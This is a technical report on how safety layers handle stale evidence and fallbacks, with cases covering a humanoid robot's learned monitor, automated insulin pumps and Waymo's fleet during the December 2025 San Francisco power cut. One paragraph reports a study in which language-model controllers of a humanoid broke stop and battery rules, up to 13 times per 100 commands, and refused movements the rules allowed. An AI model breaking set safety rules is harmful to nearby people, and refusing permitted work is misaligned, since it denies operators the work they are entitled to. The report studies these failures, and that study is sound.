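A humanoid's assurance layer needs current evidence about the fallback as well as the controller. It has to act before the robot reaches a state that PRISM would flag, because a flag means that a stop would probably fail. This requires predicting where the controller is about to take the robot, but PRISM evaluates only the present state.

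The robot can't avoid all flagged states, because its job includes reaching over a conveyor. Sun and colleagues suggest a second recovery controller that first brings the robot to a state from which it can stop. For example, it might withdraw the arms before lowering them. That takes time, and by the light-curtain formula every extra half-second adds 0.8 m to the required separation. A fallback that kept the arms in place might avoid the collision without the delay, if the robot could balance in that posture.

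XAIR could release every stop command without checking it because a stopped conveyor is safe. A humanoid should also respond to every stop command, but the right way to stop depends on its posture and surroundings. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, says that returning to a neutral stance may be risky on a slippery floor, among people, or with an object in the robot's hands. PRISM currently alerts a human operator, who must decide what to do.

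A humanoid robot still needs fresh evidence after it has stopped. China's first national standards for humanoids, due to take effect in April 2027, require readings of the robot's own body state at least 200 times a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the centre that led drafting of the motion-control part, says that a humanoid can barely move at lower rates. During a 192-millisecond watchdog timeout, a robot therefore needs about 38 new body readings just to stay upright. A network message can be much older than a balance reading and still be usable.

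A standing hold also ends when the battery runs out. Operators can attach the robot to a support harness and then switch it off, but they have to get there in time. Sitting down may be a better fallback for a long wait, because a seated robot has a shorter distance to fall. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* that Agility Robotics' Digit 5, a commercial humanoid unveiled in September 2026, can avoid people, stop, or sit down. Sitting down still requires working balance at first, so the robot has to start before a low battery or a failing joint makes it impossible.

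### A learned monitor guarding a learned controller

The Simplex architecture relies on a monitor and a fallback that engineers can verify. Here both are learned, like the controller, and the monitor's training labels come from a simulator. If the simulator models the floor incorrectly, the monitor may misclassify many states at once. When Sun and colleagues widened the range of friction in the simulator, the share of unsafe states that PRISM detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. On a floor with too much grip, the robot's feet can't slip slightly as it brakes, so it tips over them.

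Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99% of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, the second of four levels in the main international standard for functional safety. This is unconvincing because, for a safety function in frequent use, the standard limits dangerous failures *per hour*, and SIL 2 allows at most about one in a million hours. If the robot needed a correct warning once an hour and the monitor missed 0.62% of unsafe states, as in the strictest row of the table, the monitor would fail about once every 160 hours. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on PRISM, conclude more cautiously that such a monitor can reduce the risk but doesn't by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

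Fixed rules can handle some of a humanoid's decisions. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) tested language models as the decision makers for a humanoid, using text commands and invented sensor readings. The rules included stopping when a person came within 0.5 m and sitting down when the battery fell below 15%. In sessions of 100 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never, while GPT-4o mini broke them up to 13 times. Models also refused movements that the rules allowed at reduced speed, and only Gemini consistently slowed the robot instead.

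These are small, older models, but Bajrami and colleagues argue more generally that numerical limits don't need a language model. A conventional monitor can enforce them and leave the model to handle instructions such as not passing someone a knife blade first. A conventional program could also check whether an arm is over the conveyor, which might catch many of PRISM's unsafe states without a neural network. It is harder to write a rule that predicts a fall in mid-step.

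The harm from a false flag also depends on what the learned monitor can control. If flags only warn an operator or slow the robot, a false one means some lost work, but if they can delay an emergency stop while the robot withdraws its arms, a false one keeps the robot moving near a person for longer. The strictest threshold in the table would then delay 38% of the stops that could safely have begun at once, so a setting that is cautious for warnings could be dangerous when used to delay emergency stops.

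## Insulin pumps that stop automatic dosing when glucose readings lapse

An insulin pump, like a standing humanoid, can't simply switch off. In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Pumps carry only rapid-acting insulin, so glucose soon rises if delivery stops, and the user can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much insulin can cause seizures, coma or death. An automated pump that loses its glucose readings must therefore keep delivering insulin without current data on how much the user needs. Many thousands of people wear automated pumps, and researchers have followed some users for up to a year.

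### The dosing loop

A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes. The controller is a dosing algorithm that uses these readings to adjust the basal rate, a slow background flow of insulin. The user still enters the carbohydrates in each meal and confirms a larger dose, called a bolus. The pump stores a preset basal schedule, which it follows when the algorithm is off.

Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, which US regulators approved in September 2016, was the first commercial system of this kind. Medtronic's *About Auto Mode* explains that the automatic mode aims for a glucose level of 120 mg/dL and adapts to the user's recent insulin needs. Medtronic discontinued the 670G in 2021, but its replacement, the 770G, kept the same algorithm, according to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*.

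Nobody can remove insulin from the body once it is delivered. Even fast-acting insulin takes more than an hour to reach its peak effect, so a dose based on a false reading keeps lowering glucose long after a correct reading arrives.

### Ninety minutes at a constant rate

Medtronic's *MiniMed 670G System User Guide* (2018) describes a two-stage fallback. The pump usually begins with Safe Basal, a constant rate that it calculates from the user's insulin history without using current readings. If nobody resolves the cause within 90 minutes, the pump switches to Manual Mode and follows the preset schedule.

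| Trigger | Response | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor reading for more than 5 minutes | Safe Basal | Missing evidence |
| Fingerstick test differs from the sensor by 35% or more | Safe Basal | Contradictory evidence |
| Sensor may be reading too low | Safe Basal | Doubtful evidence |
| Minimum automatic rate for 2.5 hours | Safe Basal | Dosing limit |
| Maximum automatic rate for 4 hours | Safe Basal | Dosing limit |
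| At least 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or 250 mg/dL for 3 hours | Manual Mode | High glucose |

Suppose the last reading arrives at 2:00 a.m. The pump switches to Safe Basal just after 2:05, sounds a lost-signal alert at about 2:30 and enters Manual Mode at about 3:35. If the signal returns at 2:20, automatic dosing resumes without user action. After 3:35, the user has to do a fingerstick test and enter the result. The hold therefore latches only after the problem has lasted long enough to probably need a person's attention.

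Readings can also lapse while the sensor is working. The 670G's sensor needs calibrating against a fingerstick test at least every 12 hours. If a user calibrates at 6 p.m. and sleeps through the alert, the readings stop at 6 a.m. and the pump is in Manual Mode by about 7:35. Like any fixed timeout, this rule applies whether or not the sensor has drifted.

The 35% rule compares only two measurements, so it can't show which one is wrong. If the sensor reads 120 mg/dL and a fingerstick test gives 170, the pump prompts the user for another test. In Medtronic's example, the user washes his hands and repeats the test. A pump user can supply another measurement within a minute or so, whereas the 737 MAX has no third angle-of-attack sensor.

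The pump can reach a dosing limit even when every sensor reading is recent. Four hours of insulin at the maximum rate should normally have lowered glucose, so the pump prompts the user to do a fingerstick test in case the sensor is wrong. For prolonged high glucose, Medtronic tells users to check the infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body. Manual Mode sends insulin through the same tubing, so switching to it doesn't help if the tubing is blocked, although the alert does. Switching is more useful if the sensor is reading falsely high, because the algorithm might otherwise give too much insulin.

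Fingerstick results have a separate age limit. The pump accepts one from a linked meter for a bolus calculation only if it is no more than 12 minutes old. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, a 12-minute-old result is 24 mg/dL too high.

### Commands that lapse by themselves

OpenAPS is an open-source design that people with diabetes use to build their own systems. Its algorithm runs on a small computer outside the pump, so if that computer crashes or moves out of range, it can't tell the pump to stop. OpenAPS therefore adjusts insulin mainly through temporary basal rates, typically set for 30 minutes. When one runs out, the pump returns to its preset schedule without needing another message. LoopKit, the project behind the open-source system Loop, describes the same 30-minute limit. Devices on factory safety networks also react when messages no longer arrive, but usually by stopping.

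The expiry time limits the extra insulin that a lost connection can cause:

extra insulin ≤ (temporary rate − preset rate) × time remaining.

Suppose the preset rate is 1 unit per hour all day. OpenAPS caps the temporary rate at the lowest of the pump's own limit, three times the day's highest preset rate and four times the current preset rate, so the temporary rate here is at most 3 units per hour. If contact fails just after the command, the user receives at most (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 extra unit in the half hour before the command expires. If each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, a snack can correct the drop. Without an expiry time, the same command would add 16 units over an eight-hour night, which could be fatal.

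Sending a temporary rate twice only extends it slightly, whereas sending a bolus command twice doubles the dose. The original OpenAPS algorithm therefore can't give boluses. A later version gives small ones at mealtimes, with extra precautions because a bolus can't lapse. It first sets the basal rate to zero for long enough to compensate if the user absorbs less of the meal than expected. It then checks the pump's insulin reservoir and dose history, calculates the dose, and checks the reservoir again immediately before giving it. This second reservoir check can reveal that another computer has already given insulin. Each bolus is at most a third of the calculated need, so two computers that act at the same moment deliver no more than two thirds of it.

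The same expiry can be harmful when glucose is low. In that case, the original algorithm sets the basal rate to zero for 30 minutes at a time. If contact fails, the pump resumes its preset rate when the 30 minutes end, even if glucose is still low.

In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, 481 users supplied data for six months. For the median user, Loop was adjusting the basal rate at least 83% of the time. Connection and communication problems were the most common kind of issue, making up 27% of those participants reported.

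### Separate approvals for the pump and the algorithm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now has separate categories for the parts of such a system. Its *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that accept commands from another device or program. Its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers the dosing algorithm, which may normally take readings only from an approved type of sensor and send commands only to an approved type of pump.

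Both categories require manufacturers to show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it resumes. The pump rules give the example of returning to a safe, preprogrammed rate. Manufacturers must also test how the device handles commands and malfunctions during the interruption, and the device must log lost connections. Neither category sets a maximum age for a glucose reading or a time limit for the fallback, so manufacturers must justify their own limits, because drug pumps differ in what they need.

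The two parts may still share hardware. According to a filing in Innolitics's database of device clearances, Medtronic's newer algorithm runs in the pump's firmware. The Omnipod 5 algorithm, the subject of a clearance letter from FDA (2025), runs on the Pod, the part that delivers the insulin. In these products, the wireless link most likely to fail is the one from the sensor, and the algorithm can still manage the fallback without it. OpenAPS needs commands that expire because its algorithm can lose contact with the pump itself.

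### Why the 670G left automatic mode

Most recorded exits from automatic dosing did not begin with an old glucose reading. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart in the Medtronic 670G*, a crossover trial of two insulins, counted exits by cause. The table combines the counts for both insulins.

| Cause of exit | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High glucose | 359 | 30% |
| Maximum or minimum rate for too long | 338 | 28% |
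| User turned off Auto Mode or suspended the pump | 180 | 15% |
| Unidentified | 317 | 27% |

The trial did not separately count exits caused by missing readings or lapsed calibrations. If those exits are all in the unidentified group, they account for at most about a quarter of the total. The dosing-limit exits partly involve missing evidence, because the pump left automatic mode only after the user had gone 90 minutes without supplying the required fingerstick result.

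Exits from Auto Mode were frequent, especially at first. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children had 8.4 exits a week during their first two weeks in the mode and 4.2 a week in the third month.

Time in Auto Mode varied widely between groups. Duffus, Al Ta'ani and colleagues (2020) found a median of 38.5% among 96 children and young adults. In a year-long US study of 276 people, reported by the limbic, users under 26 spent 71% of the time in Auto Mode and those aged 60 or over spent 85%. Use declined over the year in the younger group and was stable in the older one.

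Medtronic's own researchers compared periods with Auto Mode on and off for 51,254 users, as Physician's Weekly reports. On average, these users spent 70.3% of their time in Auto Mode. Their glucose was within the target range of 70–180 mg/dL for 69.9% of the time with Auto Mode on and 60.9% with it off, a difference of about two hours over a full day. Some of that difference may have other causes, since illness or a failing sensor can raise glucose and also end automatic dosing.

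### Users who gave up

*One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 people aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using Auto Mode by three months, and 33% (26 people) had stopped by one year. Of those 26, 16 gave sensor problems as a reason.

Among the 92 young people in *Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020), 30% stopped using the system within six months. They rated calibrations, the number of alarms and the time it required as its worst features. Berget later reported that 49% of a similar group, probably including many of the same people, had stopped within 12 months. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, only 10 of 71 children stopped, six of them within six months. However, average time in Auto Mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at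 six months.

| Group | Follow-up | Stopped using Auto Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 79 people aged 9–61 | 12 months | 33% |
| 92 young people | 6 months | 30% |
| About 94 young people | 12 months | 49% |
| 71 Australian children | 6 months | 8% |

These results broadly support the F-16 pilot's warning that false activations would lead users to turn a protective system off, but users complained mainly about the work of keeping the evidence fresh. The surveys didn't separate that work from the exits it was meant to prevent. None of the four studies randomly assigned people to systems with more or fewer exits, so they can't show how much the exits themselves contributed to users turning the systems off.

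Training may also matter. In *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents*, participants had a structured start that began with seven days of using the sensor alone. After a year, they were still in Auto Mode 85.6% of the time, and none had dropped out. However, the programme selected its participants, which could explain some of its success.

The high-glucose rule probably made treatment harder for people who already had trouble controlling their diabetes. In the group of 92, the odds of giving up were 2.7 times higher for each extra percentage point of HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. People with higher average glucose would also reach the 250 and 300 mg/dL limits more often, so the pump would most often stop automatic dosing for the people it could help most.

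### Newer systems with fewer exits

A researcher named Bailey told The Hospitalist that regulators at first saw exits from automatic dosing as a safety feature because they regarded ordinary treatment as safe. They later accepted that automatic dosing was generally safer and allowed a newer system to have fewer exit rules. Comparing the two treatments seems right, because ending automatic dosing over a doubtful reading protects the user only if the preset rate is less risky than continuing.

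Medtronic's next algorithm left automatic mode less often. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports a trial covering more than 20,000 days of use, in which participants spent over 94% of their time in automatic mode and had 1.2 exits a week. Missing calibrations caused 0.3 of these and expired sensors another 0.2, so outdated evidence accounted for about 40% of exits. In *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System*, 4,120 users of the commercial version spent 94.1% of their time in automatic mode and had 0.9 exits a week, of which the system triggered 0.4.

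One sensor for the 780G now allows more time for late replacement. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, it lasts six days and then keeps working for a 24-hour grace period, so the user can change it at a convenient time. This should prevent some exits from automatic dosing caused by expired sensors, without requiring the algorithm to work from missing readings.

*Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2026) reports on 80 children and adolescents who used a tubeless pump with an adaptive algorithm. Four of them (5%) stopped using it within six months, compared with 30% for the 670G over the same period. But their average HbA1c at the start was 7.4%, against 8.8% in the 670G group. If the odds of stopping rise by a factor of 2.7 with each point of HbA1c, about 10% of a 670G group starting at 7.4% would have stopped. The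 difference in starting HbA1c could therefore account for most of the apparent improvement, and with only 80 participants, chance could explain the rest.

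## The Waymo fleet in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A robotaxi that stops to wait for help blocks the traffic behind it, whereas an insulin pump that leaves automatic dosing affects only one person. Many robotaxis may also need help at the same moment, as happened to Waymo's fleet in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was already carrying paying passengers without a driver.

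### From the substation fire to the suspension

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive. Traffic signals went dark across the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits until somebody answers.

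According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state regulator, requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., answers slowed down, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or call them back. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and in over 96% of these the car then drove on by itself.

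That count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the backlog at dark signals. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than three quarters of their crossings without a long wait. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistakes stops for cars when it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The authority also counts 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve the car.

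A small share of failures still caused serious trouble. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a bus or tram for 41. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The agency warns that its staff don't keep records for this purpose and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

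Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and he thought the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

The timing supports this criticism. Waymo reports no notable problems in the first hours, but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking the road. Dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3 p.m. But the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, as Waymo's staff told a city hearing in March 2026, so waiting may have looked more reasonable at the time.

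### A hold without old evidence

The car's cameras had a current view of the dark signal, so its evidence had not expired. But the driving system also needed a remote employee's confirmation before crossing, and the car waited until it arrived.

It is also unclear whether an assurance layer was involved. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driving system starts each request and can reject the answer, but public documents don't show whether a separate component inside that system triggers these requests. So although the case is good evidence of how holds can affect a fleet, it is weak evidence about the Simplex architecture.

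At the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Waymo's lawyer Jack Stoddard said that the company had deliberately biased its cars towards requesting confirmation during the early stages of deployment, and that this had worked in smaller outages. Extra requests do little harm while staff are free to answer them. This approach also assumes that a car can wait safely, which is doubtful in the middle of a junction, as it is for a humanoid robot in mid-step.

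### A worked example of the queue

Nobody outside Waymo can reconstruct the backlog. Seven developers of self-driving vehicles, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The numbers in this example are therefore invented, but the ratio of 40 cars per employee is close to Waymo's in February 2026, when the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles.

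Suppose 20 employees look after 800 cars and take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 2,400 requests an hour. On a normal day each car sends one request every two hours. That makes 400 requests and 200 minutes of work an hour, which keeps an average of 3.3 employees busy.

Then the signals go dark, and each car drives for only 10 minutes before it needs another answer. If the staff could respond at once, the fleet would make about 4,570 requests an hour, nearly twice what they can clear. A queue therefore grows until enough cars are standing still that requests fall to 40 a minute, the rate the staff can handle. With 800 cars in the fleet, each then gets an answer every 800/40 = 20 minutes. It drives for 10 of those minutes, queues for 9.5 and spends the last half-minute with an employee, so half the fleet is standing still at any moment.

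In general, for N cars that each drive D minutes between requests, and s employees who take h minutes per request,

cycle = the larger of D + h and N × h / s,

and the share of the fleet standing still is 1 − D / cycle. This leaves out the short waits that occur when several requests happen to coincide.

| Driving time between requests | Employees busy | Wait for an employee | Cars standing still, of 800 |
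|---|---|---|---|
| 120 min | 3.3 | None | 3 |
| 30 min | 13 | None | 13 |
| 10 min | 20 | 9.5 min | 400 |
| 5 min | 20 | 14.5 min | 600 |
| 2 min | 20 | 17.5 min | 720 |

Once every employee is busy, more frequent requests don't change the 20-minute cycle, but the cars spend more of it waiting and less of it driving. Fleet size has a similar threshold. The same 20 employees could just about keep up with 400 cars that each needed help after 10 minutes of driving, but with 800 cars, half would be waiting at any given time. This may be why a protocol that worked in Waymo's early years failed in December.

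The queue also grows quickly. If requests arrive at random, about 250 cars are stopped 10 minutes after the signals fail, and about 350 after 20 minutes. Waymo suspended its service roughly 55 minutes after the surge began. The real surge was probably more gradual, since the signals had been dark for hours by then. Even so, a manager who waits to see whether a queue will clear may lose most of the time available to prevent it.

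### Holds that arrive together

Normally, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or a confusing roadworks sign. With an average of 3.3 employees busy, unrelated requests would occupy more than 15 of them less than a millionth of the time, so a staff of 20 looks like more than enough. A power cut gives every car in the area the same reason to request help. Engineers call this a common cause, and it means the everyday average cannot predict the peak.

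An emergency can also make the holds harder to end. Waymo had begun returning some cars to its depot at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power. Emergency dispatchers had about 40% more calls than usual, and gridlock slows any crew sent to fetch a stopped car. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that some experts first suspected the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blames the backlog, but a longer outage or an earthquake could also cut the connection, and adding remote employees would not help then.

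Some holds also caused others. Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that handling the queue of requests poorly can add delays beyond those caused by a shortage of staff. Suppose three Waymos are lined up at a junction and the third asks for confirmation first. If staff answer requests in order of arrival, they will clear the third car while the cars ahead still block it. Its confirmation may expire before it reaches the junction, and it would then have to ask again. To avoid this, staff would have to consider the three cars' requests together.

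Other events in 2026 stopped many robotaxis at once, for different reasons. On 31 March, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan, in central China, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours because their cars had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions but no injuries, and attributes the stops to safety functions triggered by the suspected failure. If so, each car may have behaved as its designers intended, even though together they blocked an expressway.

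On 4 July, dozens of Waymos stalled in the traffic after San Francisco's fireworks. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that several ran out of battery and crews had to tow them. One traffic jam was enough to make the fleet fail together, without a power cut.

### More staff, or fewer questions

The simplest remedy is to hire more remote staff. In the example, 800 cars that each request help every 10 minutes need at least 39 employees, and on a normal day more than 90% of those employees would be idle. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the regulator that no company could keep enough operators for unexpected emergencies. A company could share staff between cities, since few emergencies affect all of them at once, but a surge in one city might then delay answers everywhere. Hurried staff may also make more mistakes. Federal investigators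 found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote employee gave the car incorrect information.

Waymo's main remedy is to let the cars handle more junctions without asking an employee. If the cars in the example could handle three of every four such junctions alone, they would drive for 40 minutes between requests, about 10 employees would be busy, and the queue would disappear. This looks like the most effective option, but it removes a human check at the junctions where the cars were least certain.

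Police also directed traffic by hand at some junctions during the power cut, so a car can't treat every dark signal as an ordinary four-way stop. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The company is correcting this with a software update, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. A car that misreads an officer's signal is more dangerous if it no longer requests human confirmation before crossing, though the recall is not evidence that the new blackout rules caused the fault.

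### Rules for the whole fleet

A company can also make one decision for all its cars. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and its staff can now mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region do not need to contact remote staff about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

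Such an alert could work quickly. In the example, requests jump from about 7 a minute to nearly 80, so they would cross a threshold of 20 within the first minute or so. But one wrong decision would affect every car in the region. The blackout mark can also go out of date as power returns street by street, so cars would still have to obey any working signal, and someone would have to renew or remove the mark.

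### Pulling over before the queue forms

A car that expects a long wait could leave the traffic lane. Several of the companies that Markey questioned said their cars often do this when they can't reach remote staff in time. Smith argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should get a lower rating for automation. It would be easy to add a time limit to the hold, so that the car parks if no answer comes within, say, a minute. But the car needs a free space within reach, and in the middle of a junction it may have none. It would be better for the car to ask for confirmation while it can still turn off or park.

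Parking the whole fleet early would have prevented many trips that the cars could have completed. Waymo would have lost nearly five hours of service, including thousands of successful crossings, if it had suspended service at 1:09 p.m., but less than one hour if it had done so at 5 p.m. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, told the hearing that the company did not cancel trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

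A late suspension takes time to have its full effect. Most of the incident reports that San Francisco collected came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. The cars still had to find parking or drive back through the same dark junctions, and the staff still had a queue to clear. An operator deciding when to suspend service therefore has to allow for the time the fleet needs to get off the road, much as a fallback has to take over while it can still recover.

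These measures work best together. The alert and the blackout mark can prevent most of the requests, and with a time limit, cars can move out of the way when staff can't answer the rest. It is hard to judge from normal operation whether the combination would work in an emergency, because only a few employees are ever busy at such times. San Francisco has asked regulators to require both emergency plans that scale with fleet size and exercises with city agencies to test them.

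The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo to explain its procedures for major disruptions, found the answer responsive, and let the company expand to more of California in August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December power cut. The commission's staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review because the state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

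## How the designs compare, and what holds cost in completed work

The table lists the nine cases in the order in which the report describes them.

| Case | Evidence | How the layer judges expiry | Last check | On expiry | What ends the hold | Results from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signal | Signed proof of intact software | Age limit computed from speed and distance | Roadside unit, when it decides | Refuses the request | New request with a fresher proof | Laboratory, simulated vehicle |
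| Sensor network | Approval from a language model | Horizon computed from margin and recent change | Gate, before the change takes effect | Applies the fallback | Another approval that arrives in time | Simulation |
| Delivery robot | Route and pedestrian predictions | Deadline computed by simulating the stop | Robot's clock | Brakes | New route that passes the safety check | Simulation, partly with a real onboard computer |
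| Factory cell | Assumptions about the line | Fixed time limits and version numbers | Gateway or PLC | Refuses the command | New command from the planner | Laboratory, no physical machine |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two angle-of-attack readings | Difference above 5.5 degrees for a set period | Flight software, throughout the flight | Turns MCAS off | Repair by mechanics | Deployed aircraft |
| Adaptive robot arm | Learned safety certificate | Statistical score reaches a threshold | Monitor, at every step | Stops and locks the brakes | Correction of the controller between runs | Simulation |
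| Humanoid robot | Safety messages over a wireless link | Fixed limit of 192 ms | Software PLC on the robot | Comes to a balanced standstill | Reset by an operator | Laboratory |
| Insulin pump | Glucose readings | Fixed limit of about 5 minutes | Pump | Constant rate, then preset schedule | Returning signal, or the user after 90 minutes | Deployed product |
| Robotaxi | Confirmation from remote staff | Answer still missing, whatever its age | Driving system, before crossing | Waits | Answer from an employee | Deployed service |

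The aircraft row stands for the section on contradictory measurements, whose mobile-network results come from simulations.

Most of these designs put the last check in the component that carries out the action, or right next to it. Most of the fallbacks also need less information than the controller they replace, although the humanoid still needs balance readings to stand still.

Shraga and colleagues propose a "freshness contract" that would suit most of the nine designs. Each approval would include the action and situation that the judge checked, the time of the underlying reading, a rule for when the approval expires, and a fallback that engineers have justified for that machine. Commands in the factory cell already include much of this, along with an optional instruction to run at reduced speed.

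### Fixed and computed time limits

The humanoid's watchdog and the insulin pump each apply a fixed time limit. The traffic signal, the sensor network and the delivery robot recompute their limits from speed, distance or recent change. A computed limit causes fewer false holds but is only as reliable as the figures used to compute it.

A fixed limit makes more sense when the layer can't work out how much time it has. If a safety link goes silent, the robot can't tell how urgent the missing message was. Some of the computed designs also have a fixed maximum. The sensor network's gate caps its horizon, and the delivery robot never plans to keep moving for more than 10 seconds. This combination seems safest, since the computed limit shortens when danger is near and the cap limits the harm if the calculation gives far too much time.

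*Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026) avoids a cut-off altogether. In this navigation system for city streets, a slow vision-language model advises a fast planner, and the advice loses weight as it ages:

weight = exp(−age / τ).

With τ at 3 seconds, advice that is 2 seconds old keeps 51% of its weight, and advice that is 10 seconds old keeps 4%. The argument for discounting gradually is that network delays vary widely, so a hard limit could switch the advice from fully trusted to ignored at the worst moment. In the system's simulation, the discount slightly increased the position error at a delay of 2 seconds, because the simulated advice never became wrong. Gradual discounting works only for advice that a planner can blend with other information. A conveyor either restarts or doesn't, so a gate that controls one still needs a cut-off.

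### Who may end a hold

The designs differ more on whether a person has to end the hold. The traffic signal, the sensor network, the delivery robot and the factory cell can all resume without one when good evidence arrives. The 737 MAX needs a mechanic, the humanoid an operator and the robotaxi a remote employee.

Automatic release is reasonable when the new evidence removes the reason for the hold, as a fresh proof of integrity does. But if two sensors disagree and then agree again, the fault may still be there, and someone should look for it. A person should also decide when to release a machine that somebody may be reaching into, because the machine's readings may not show whether anyone is.

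Requiring a person to release holds makes them longer, and one person can attend to only so many machines. The insulin pump's two-stage rule is a sensible compromise for evidence that often comes back by itself, although many users still gave up on automatic dosing, as the insulin-pump section describes.

### The productive share of time

A simple model gives the cost of holds in lost working time. Let U be the average working time between holds and H the average length of a hold. Then

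productive share = U / (U + H).

| Working time between holds | Holds of 30 s | Holds of 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 80% | 96% |

The productive share of time depends only on the ratio of H to U, so halving the length of every hold helps as much as halving the number of holds. Suppose a machine stops for 30 seconds after every 2 minutes of work, and four in five of these holds are false. Eliminating the false holds raises the time between holds to 10 minutes and the productive share from 80% to 95%. Keeping every hold but renewing the evidence in 5 seconds instead of 30 raises the share from 80% to 96%, and doesn't require identifying the false holds.

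H has to include all the time between the last useful work and the next, such as the time to restart. Some fallbacks keep part of the work going during a hold. If the machine then works at a fraction q of its normal rate, the share becomes (U + qH) / (U + H). Working at half speed during holds, the machine that stops every 2 minutes would get 90% of its work done instead of 80%.

The model treats each machine separately, which is wrong for a fleet that shares its staff. In the queue example from the Waymo section, H rose as holds became more frequent.

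### Why a tighter freshness bound is expensive

A tighter freshness bound reduces stale actions but causes false holds. D'Agati and colleagues note that the formula for false holds in the factory-cell section also applies to stale actions, if λ is the rate of only those changes that make the action wrong. The probability that evidence of age a is no longer true is then 1 − exp(−λa).

Suppose such a change happens once every 200 seconds on average, and the system renews its evidence every 10 seconds. Proposals arrive at random moments, so the evidence behind them is anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds old. The table gives the results for 1,000 proposals, counting only the first decision on each.

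| Evidence renewed every | Freshness bound | Stale actions | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | 25 | 0 |
| 10 s | 5 s | 6 | 482 |
| 10 s | 2 s | 1 | 776 |
| 2 s | 2 s | 5 | 0 |

Tightening the bound from 10 seconds to 5 causes about 26 false holds for each stale action it prevents. Tightening it from 5 seconds to 2 causes about 57, because the evidence it now rejects is younger and more likely to be correct. Renewing the evidence every 2 seconds prevents four fifths of the stale actions without any false holds.

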